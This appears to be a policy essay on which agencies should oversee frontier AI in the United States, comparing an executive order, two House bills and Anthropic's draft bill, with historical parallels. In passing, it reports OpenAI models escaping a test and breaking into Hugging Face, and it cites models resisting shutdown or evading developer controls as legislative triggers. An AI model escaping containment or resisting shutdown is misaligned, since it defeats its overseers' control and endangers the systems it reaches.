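Software risk is harder to assess because nobody can reliably estimate how often software will fail. The standard therefore also considers how much control the software has. Where software acts autonomously and an error could be catastrophic, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Large AI models are poorly suited to this approach because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that engineers cannot read as they would read code.

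### The arms race and the acceptable level of danger

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is weakening these practices. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. No legislature has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, so AI companies and some AI safety organisations have decided for themselves. The supposed race with China makes slow, careful assessment look like a danger to the nation. Khlaaf and West point out that American engineers developed strict risk analysis during a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

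Some critics think familiar safety terms disguise a change in how AI risks are assessed. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in specific conditions. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set the standard that the system has to meet. AI developers also use general tests of ability to support claims about military systems. But a model's score on puzzles reveals little about whether it can safely help choose military targets, just as an aviation regulator would not certify a "generic" vehicle.

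Khlaaf and West argue that using commercial models in military networks will make the country less secure, because the models bring new weaknesses, including flaws in their training data and supply chains that an adversary could exploit. Policies justified by an arms race would then create the vulnerability they were supposed to prevent.

The argument about method is convincing. MIL-STD-882 allows an official to accept a high risk for an urgent mission, but the official has to say so. A general capability test has no such step, so the military could accept the same risk without anyone deciding to.

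They offer much less evidence that officials now accept more risk. Their main example is a Pentagon task force that examined generative AI in terms of its capabilities and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. They do not compare the risks officials accepted on similar systems before and after talk of an arms race began. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use, which suggests that some caution survived. Their doubts about what AI can do are less convincing since Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems, though a powerful model can still be unreliable.

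The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic gives some support to the argument that security concerns displace other risk assessment, because the company's doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous warfare were an ordinary safety objection. But the Pentagon said it had no interest in using Claude that way, so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon lowered a safety threshold.

### Leaving familiar harms to existing law

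Some people would welcome a shift of attention towards security. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that new rules should concentrate on what AI makes possible for the first time, such as helping people without scientific training to develop biological weapons. He considers discrimination, deceptive media and most other harms to be older problems that existing law can deal with after modest changes. Broad AI rules, he argues, would burden the makers of "boring AI", such as tutoring programs and appointment schedulers, and would hurt small companies most because they can't afford large compliance departments.

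There is a good case that the British institute's narrower focus is a sensible division of labour. Few organisations can safely test whether a model helps to make a pathogen, but universities and journalists can test hiring software for bias.

AI can infer an illness or a pregnancy from data that people shared for other reasons, and Frazier himself accepts that privacy laws based on consent cannot deal with this. The law covering a familiar kind of harm can therefore become inadequate, and officials will notice only if someone keeps checking.

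Existing law also needs people to enforce it. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant is suing a maker of hiring software under ordinary discrimination law, and in 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claims go forward as a collective action. But in April of that year President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group in practice, which is often how biased software does harm. He justified the order on grounds of equal treatment and merit, not security.

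### Civilian action in 2026

Security concerns have not stopped civilian regulators from investigating AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive practices, which requires no finding about national security.

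States have also regulated AI. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In September the two largest American school districts restricted student use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

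These measures show that security concerns have not completely displaced attention to other risks, but they are weaker evidence that those risks are being assessed. The FTC mostly investigates after something has gone wrong. A school ban keeps pupils away from a product but does not establish whether it harms them, and the Illinois law does not require employers to test their software for bias before using it.

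States may also have acted partly because the federal government would not. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It is the closest American example of a security argument used against a duty to prevent another kind of harm. The motives were mixed, though, because the order also objected to costs to business and claimed that the Colorado law might force AI models to give false answers.

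### Why the cause is hard to establish

Kyle renamed the British institute seven months after a new government took office, and three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A wish to please Washington would be enough to explain the new name, but so would the evidence Kyle cited, a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

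In the United States, the same administration that stressed competition with China was also hostile to regulation and to work on fairness. Civilian risk assessment can also weaken when security is not the stated reason. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, mainly to simplify the rules and help European companies compete.

In the British case, the bias tests had dropped out of the published results by May 2024, under the previous government, so the 2025 decision probably confirmed a choice the institute had already made. Staffing and spending records from early 2024, broken down by type of harm, would show whether researchers moved from bias to security work or whether the bias tests were a one-off demonstration. Neither government has published these figures, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it cannot reveal the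 full scope of its methods and objectives.

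## Whether security agencies or civilian regulators should oversee frontier AI

The agency that tests an AI model largely decides which harms anyone looks for. Intelligence officers will first want to know whether a model can break into networks, while a consumer regulator will want to know whether it deceives or injures customers. In 2026 American politicians argued over which agencies should examine frontier models and who could stop a dangerous one. The White House gave most of the leading roles to security agencies, but the most detailed bill in Congress would give them to the Commerce Department.

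### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed the order that made federal vetting of new models voluntary. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. By then the administration had been debating the national security dangers of AI-assisted hacking for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

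The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this process for new models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House officials, CISA and the Pentagon.
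3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

Taking part is voluntary for developers. The order does not let officials delay a release, demand changes to a model or set up a licensing system. The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners rather than the public release, so the government may see a model well before ordinary customers do.

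The rest of the order instructs federal agencies. They must strengthen their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and prosecutors must prioritise AI-assisted hacking. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach, and say it gives the NSA and the Treasury central roles in oversight.

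The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

The Commerce Department houses CAISI, the centre that had been the government's main public tester of AI models. Under the June order, Commerce only gives advice, through the head of its standards agency. The order does not require the NSA to consult Commerce about the threshold, and it never mentions CAISI. Commerce created the centre without a specific statute, which helps explain why officials could rename and redirect it so easily. A 2024 Senate bill would have given the centre a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it.

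A civilian department can act as abruptly as a security agency if its legal powers allow it. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the June order against foreign users of Anthropic's new models, Roll Call (2026) reports. It used this compulsory security power ten days after Trump had signed an order built on voluntary cooperation.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as head of a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". It is supposed to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The week before, Trump hosted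 AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

The task force includes civilian regulators as well as security officials, although the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as heading it alongside Clayton. Clayton, who took office in August, previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, and is not a career intelligence officer (ODNI, 2026, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director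 Of National Intelligence*).

Still, his office oversees agencies that work mostly in secret and against foreign targets. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police and subpoena powers, partly because lawmakers did not want spies supervising Americans at home. Trump assigned the task force coordination and outreach and gave it no power to inspect or stop a model, though it could still influence what agencies with those powers do.

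### Three proposals for stopping a model

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July, about a week after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. In October *Politico* published a third proposal, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

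| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce, with private verifiers that it licenses | Homeland Security, acting through CISA | Commerce, with private evaluators that register with it |
| Trigger for stopping a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
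| Evidence | A written finding with reasons, though a first order needs only a preliminary one | The secretary's determination, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | The government's case to a judge, with evaluators' reports available to Commerce |
| Who can stop it | The commerce secretary, for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 | The homeland security secretary, with no time limit | A federal judge in Washington |
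| Transparency | Commerce publishes final orders, and companies publish assessments, both with redactions | Congress gets a report, but companies' submissions stay confidential | Evaluators tell Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Appeal | A hearing within 30 days of applying, then a court once the order is final | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, or an appeals court within 60 days | The court decides before any halt |

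The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

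"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Safety engineers want society to decide how much danger is acceptable, and this definition gives an answer but sets no numerical limit. Verifiers would have to work out what the definition means for each model, using methods that Commerce approves.

The bill's computing threshold is a weak point. The Commerce Department can raise it but not lower it, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

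The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to train. These companies must be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and must report an incident within 15 days. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the switch works only on systems the company runs, not on other people's copies of an open-weight model.

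The proposals would operate differently if tests before release showed that a model could quickly break into hospital networks across the country. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend work on the model at once if the danger was imminent and large enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a judge. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could do nothing because no incident would have occurred. Under the existing order, the NSA might know about the danger but could not force the developer to act.

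The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have to report it as a loss of control, but Commerce could not stop the models unless they threatened a catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act sets no such threshold for loss of control, but it excludes events during structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion still applies once a model escapes the test.

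The bill that relies on a security agency thus mostly covers malfunctioning systems, while the bill that relies on Commerce also covers AI help with weapons. Even the FRONTIER Act would put its regulator under a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The choice of agency is easier to separate from the choice of which dangers to cover than the public argument suggests.

### What Anthropic's draft would change

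Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act but makes it harder for the government to act. It requires an imminent risk, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reports, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

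*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department did not have to ask a court before restricting Anthropic's models in June. The draft also lets a developer pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

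Anthropic would gain commercially from a rule that makes its products hard to block. Unusually, officials have also used security powers against it, and Judge Lin found one of those actions unlawful. Requiring a judge's approval would protect any developer from similar unlawful actions. It would also delay action in an emergency, though judges already approve some urgent searches within hours.

The FRONTIER Act would address the same worry differently, by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds. The Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic on the company's conduct as a supplier and on contract terms, so this clause would probably not have prevented it.

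None of the three proposals is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both House bills were still pending in October and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Senator John Kennedy's separate bill, which would have left a kill switch under private control, failed to pass the Senate in September.

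### When "cybersecurity" replaces an argument

The FRONTIER Act's supporters say AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". In October, Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) addressed the dispute over who should be in charge in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*. They welcome Congress's new interest, but warn that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

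The June order shows how this can happen. Hacking is the AI danger the NSA knows best, so the order calls for measuring models' hacking ability, and the result determines which models the government examines. Nobody had to argue that hacking deserves more attention than engineered disease or systems that resist control. The national security label also leaves other choices unsettled, such as how much risk to accept for a useful product and whether anyone should publish a powerful model for free download.

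For a model like Mythos, though, "cybersecurity" accurately describes the main danger. The term gives officials something specific to test, which "AI safety" often does not. Civilian agencies also have words that can be used to end an argument early, and in American AI policy "innovation" has been used this way at least as often as "security."

Komaitis (2026), a longtime internet policy specialist, reaches a similar worry from the opposite direction in the May essay *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*. Komaitis thinks governments exaggerated security risks for years to justify rules that keep data inside national borders and other controls, but that the danger is now real. Google, for example, had recently disclosed what seemed to be one of the first cases of hackers using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

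Komaitis argues that even a real danger does not justify centralised state control. Because networks connect countries, an insecure device in one country can help attackers disrupt a hospital in another. If governments restrict access to the best defensive AI, the countries they exclude become easier targets, and attackers can then use those countries' systems against everyone else. Fear also tends to reinforce itself, because each government that sees AI as a weakness has a reason to restrict it further. Komaitis would rely more on shared standards, open research and cooperation between governments, companies and independent experts.

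The June restriction on Anthropic's models supports this argument, since it cut off an ally's testers at Britain's AI Security Institute. The proposed alternative is weaker. Komaitis admits that international cooperation on AI is fragmented, and cites a United Nations working group on digital security that repeatedly failed to agree on substantive final reports. That example overstates the failure, because the group did adopt a final report by consensus in July 2025, though the agreement did not stop states from hacking one another. Cooperation among defenders also leaves open who should restrain a developer whose model is about to cause serious harm.

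### What security agencies do well

The NSA watches how foreign intelligence services break into American networks, and it can test a model against software flaws that are not publicly known. A civilian tester without that information might rate a model as harmless when it could defeat the most important defences. Classifying some tests also makes sense, because developers who know the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers who know them can learn which weaknesses worry the government.

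Security agencies can also move quickly. The June order gave them 60 days to produce tests and a framework. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its main rules. It would give the largest companies up to a year after the first verifier with room for them is licensed. But the Act's emergency power has no such delay, so the civilian route would be slow only for routine oversight.

Whether a security agency has the staff to carry out an AI mandate depends on the agency. The NSA employs far more technical specialists than CAISI does, but the Kill Switch Act would rely on CISA, which has had heavy staff cuts.

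Developers may also trust an intelligence agency to guard an unreleased model, which could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The NSA has a mixed record of protecting its own secrets. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published some of the agency's hacking tools, and the 2017 WannaCry attack used one of them and disabled computers in British hospitals.

A more lasting problem is that the NSA both defends networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws endangers the networks the agency defends, but it also helps the agency break into others. When the NSA sets the threshold in secret, outsiders cannot tell which of these two missions it put first.

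### What civilian regulators do well

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to propose each rule in public and take comments before adopting it. In a hearing on an emergency order, the department would have to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and the verifiers' assessments, which would let officials who do not answer to the president see the evidence.

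The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, and the NSA can change its threshold without telling the public. This matters little while the scheme is voluntary, but it would matter a great deal if officials later used the classification to decide who may export a model or sell to the government.

A civilian regulator can also draw on more kinds of knowledge than a security agency. It takes biologists to judge whether a model makes a pathogen easier to produce, and psychologists to judge whether it harms vulnerable users. The FRONTIER Act would allow expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, though it leaves ordinary harms to consumer, privacy and civil rights law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks, but it expressly leaves states free to protect children and to regulate how companies use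 AI.

The bill would limit scrutiny by the public and the courts. Companies could remove trade secrets and anything that affects national security from what they publish, and the public could not use freedom of information law to get the verifiers' full reports. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee. A developer might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to hear an ordinary challenge to a first emergency order, although it could challenge the constitutionality of the law itself at any time.

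Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because it would regulate AI while promoting American industry. The commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary and could overrule that official on an emergency order. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

### Dividing the work

All of these schemes involve both security agencies and civilian regulators. Commerce advises under the June order, and the intelligence director would advise under the Kill Switch Act. The schemes differ mainly in who makes the final decision and who sees the reasons for it.

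The United States had a similar argument over computer security in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including many that held no classified information. Congress objected, and in 1987 it made the agency now called NIST responsible for civilian standards, with technical advice from the NSA. This arrangement kept standards public, but NIST was still vulnerable to bad advice from the NSA. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The next year, cryptographers showed that whoever designed the method could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. NIST did not withdraw it until 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicions that this had happened. Outside reviewers then urged NIST to hire enough experts to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

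CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, offers another model. The director of national intelligence analyses the threat from each deal but has no vote. AI oversight could separate analysis from decisions in the same way, but with less secrecy. The NSA would run classified hacking tests, scientists elsewhere would test for biological and other dangers, and a civilian regulator would decide and publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could. This would work only if the regulator had enough qualified staff with security clearances to question what the NSA told it.

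Classified evidence would still cause problems on appeal. The FRONTIER Act would entitle a developer to everything the commerce secretary relied on, but its hearing rules don't cover classified intelligence. The secretary might have to choose between exposing a source and leaving out the best evidence. Congress addressed a similar problem in criminal trials in 1980 by letting judges approve unclassified summaries for the defence in place of secret documents. A similar clause would let Commerce use NSA intelligence while still giving the developer a summary it could respond to.

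## What the security frame gained and cost in research, health and climate policy

The dispute over who should oversee frontier AI is too recent to show how security agencies would use new powers over many years. Scientific research, public health and climate policy have been treated as security issues for longer. In each field, people expected the security label to bring attention, money or firm action, and researchers have since measured some of the results.

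### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage and trade secret theft. The Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had some link to China. These figures partly reflect where prosecutors chose to look, but some of the thefts were serious. Olsen (2022), announcing the programme's end in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, cited stolen semiconductor technology and seeds that had taken years and millions of dollars to develop for pharmaceutical use.

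The department never defined a China Initiative case, so the fullest count comes from journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, who identified 77 by December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant a scientist had not told an American funder about Chinese jobs or money. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the people and organisations charged had been convicted, partly because some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China.

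| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine technology | 20 years in prison |
| You Xiaorong, chemist | Stealing formulas for drink can coatings | 14 years in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about Chinese ties and hiding income | Conviction, home confinement and a fine |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding a Chinese university post from NASA | Acquittal in 2021, after a mistrial |
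| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese ties from a funder | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | Judges threw out every conviction by 2024 |

Tao's case shows how hard it was to prosecute an undisclosed job as a serious crime. A judge threw out his fraud convictions because prosecutors could not show that he had schemed to deprive the funding agencies or the university of anything (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court then voted two to one to reverse his remaining conviction, for making a false statement, according to the South China Morning Post's *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction*.

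Funders have good reason to ask about foreign income, which may create a conflict of interest or pay for work they already fund. But prosecutors did not charge Chen, Hu or Tao with passing secrets to China. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, therefore wanted the Justice Department to separate research integrity from espionage.

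Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, ended the programme in February 2022. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven it, but said grouping the cases under one name had created "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said the loss of trust could weaken national security. In future, prosecutors in research cases would consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, how it affected national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative remedy would be enough.

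Civilian agencies were not always gentler with researchers. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the NIH's inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions. Some lost their funding or their jobs, though few faced criminal investigation. An NIH director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column in a medical journal.

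### What happened to the scientists

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those with experience of federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers were volunteers, not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the harm. Few had left the country. Money and prestige in China were also drawing back a steadily rising number of scientists before 2018, although the number rose faster afterwards in most fields.

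Publication records give better evidence because they show what scientists did. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to those whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. Citations of new papers fell in both groups after 2018, mainly because recent papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 for scientists with co-authors in China and 0.87 for the rest. The difference of 0.09, or about 9 per cent, is a first estimate of the damage. Adjusting for earlier output and ethnicity raises it to about 10 per cent. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which their records before 2018 support. The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic.

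Other papers have used the same approach to study different outcomes. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked at funding and who stopped publishing. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to follow students as well. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect in China.

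| Study | Groups compared | Change after tensions rose |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China, 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with co-authors in China, 13,685 similar scientists without | 17.5% less federal funding; 92% still publishing by the end of 2021, against 95% |
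| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and researchers, and others | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate, 4% less likely to stay afterwards; researchers' output down 8–11% |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors, and with European ones | 6% fewer citations, 9% fewer papers in top journals |

The China Initiative did not cause all of the damage. The NIH inquiries began three months earlier, and none of these studies can fully separate their effects. Flynn and colleagues found that many of the effects started around 2016, before either programme, and affected people investigators were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. They attribute much of the change to a general sense of hostility, which suggests that a government cannot undo the harm just by ending a programme.

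Many scientists adapted by changing what they studied, which protected some of their funding. Li and colleagues found that switching did not help scientists who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or working in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

The gains are harder to measure. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that research protections "are having an effect" because technical collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019. But fewer joint papers are a gain only if the lost projects were dangerous. Aghion and colleagues estimate that researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if they had not lost American partners. Someone who sees science as a race might call that a success, but China's output kept rising and the programme's stated aim was to stop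 espionage. None of these studies measures how many thefts the programme prevented.

AI companies face a similar problem. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Yet American AI depends heavily on Chinese talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned theirs in the United States.

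A broad campaign against people with Chinese ties could therefore weaken the laboratories it was meant to protect. Ordinary law can deal with some thefts. In 2024, two years after the China Initiative ended, prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets. But the case for secrecy is stronger at an AI company than in most university departments, because a thief who copies an unreleased model gets the whole product, while academic scientists publish most of their results.

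Lawyers already see the old pattern returning. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, on a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. Fisher's evidence comes from legal practice, not a count of all cases. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* recommends protecting particular secrets while keeping scientific channels open where the public benefit is clear, as it says the United States did in the early Cold War.

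### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue, the effect of AIDS in Africa. Supporters of the meeting argued that the disease could weaken armies and governments and so lead to war. In July the Council adopted Resolution 1308, stating that AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". The practical measures it sought were modest, mainly prevention training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers.

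After AIDS was framed as a security issue, annual spending on it in poorer countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to $8.3 billion in 2005, according to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), worth $15 billion over five years. The American government credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives.

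The security argument probably deserves only part of the credit. Generic drugs had cut the price of treatment from more than $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars, which made mass treatment affordable for the first time. Campaigners and churches were also pressing for action, and Bush presented PEPFAR to Congress as "a work of mercy". Drezner credits security arguments with helping to raise the money but accepts that they may have exaggerated the danger. In a reply to him, Think Global Health, a health policy website, also stresses PEPFAR's humanitarian purpose.

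Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, described the difficulty in a 2006 article, *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* Elbe accepted that the label could bring attention and money, but feared that it would also:

- move decisions from civil society to armies and intelligence agencies, which might override the rights of people with HIV
- make infected people look like the threat, when campaigners were trying to reduce stigma
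- put soldiers and officials ahead of other patients, because the state needs them to keep order
- lead rich countries to help where their own interests were at stake

PEPFAR is a rough test of the fear about countries. In 2002 American intelligence analysts named Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China as large countries of strategic importance where AIDS was about to spread. If funding had followed strategic importance, all five should have been high priorities. Only Nigeria and Ethiopia were among PEPFAR's original 15 focus countries, most of which were African states with severe epidemics. The programme also mainly treated civilians. Elbe's fears about who would come first therefore largely did not come true in the biggest programme, perhaps because health agencies ran most of it.

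Jeremy Shiffman, a political scientist, examined donor spending from 1992 to 2005 and concluded that AIDS funding was probably displacing other health aid, although a quadrupling of total health aid softened the effect. In several African countries, foreign money for AIDS approached or exceeded the entire national health budget. The security label is only one possible reason why donors favored AIDS, since campaigners had also made the disease unusually visible.

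In 2006 Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae reviewed the evidence for the original claim about armies. They found little support for the common belief that African soldiers had much higher HIV infection rates than civilians, or that AIDS was causing armies and states to collapse. Although the argument behind it was weak, the security label had helped a worthwhile cause. A similarly weak argument for AI policy could also have good results, but officials who believed it might prepare for the wrong danger.

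### Pandemics and the limits of alarm

A fast-moving pandemic fits the idea of a security threat better than AIDS does, because it can kill people and shut down essential services within weeks. But treating it as a security threat can damage the cooperation needed to stop it. When governments feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu in the 2000s, rich countries rushed to stockpile vaccines and drugs. Indonesia realised that its people would be among the last to get them. From late 2006 it withheld virus samples from the World Health Organization's sharing system. Foreign companies relied on that system to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford.

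In a 2010 article, Elbe argued that treating bird flu as a security threat had helped turn virus sharing into something countries bargained over. Countries reached a new agreement on samples and vaccines in 2011. AI security creates a similar temptation to bargain, since a government that cannot use the best defensive models has less reason to share what it knows about attacks.

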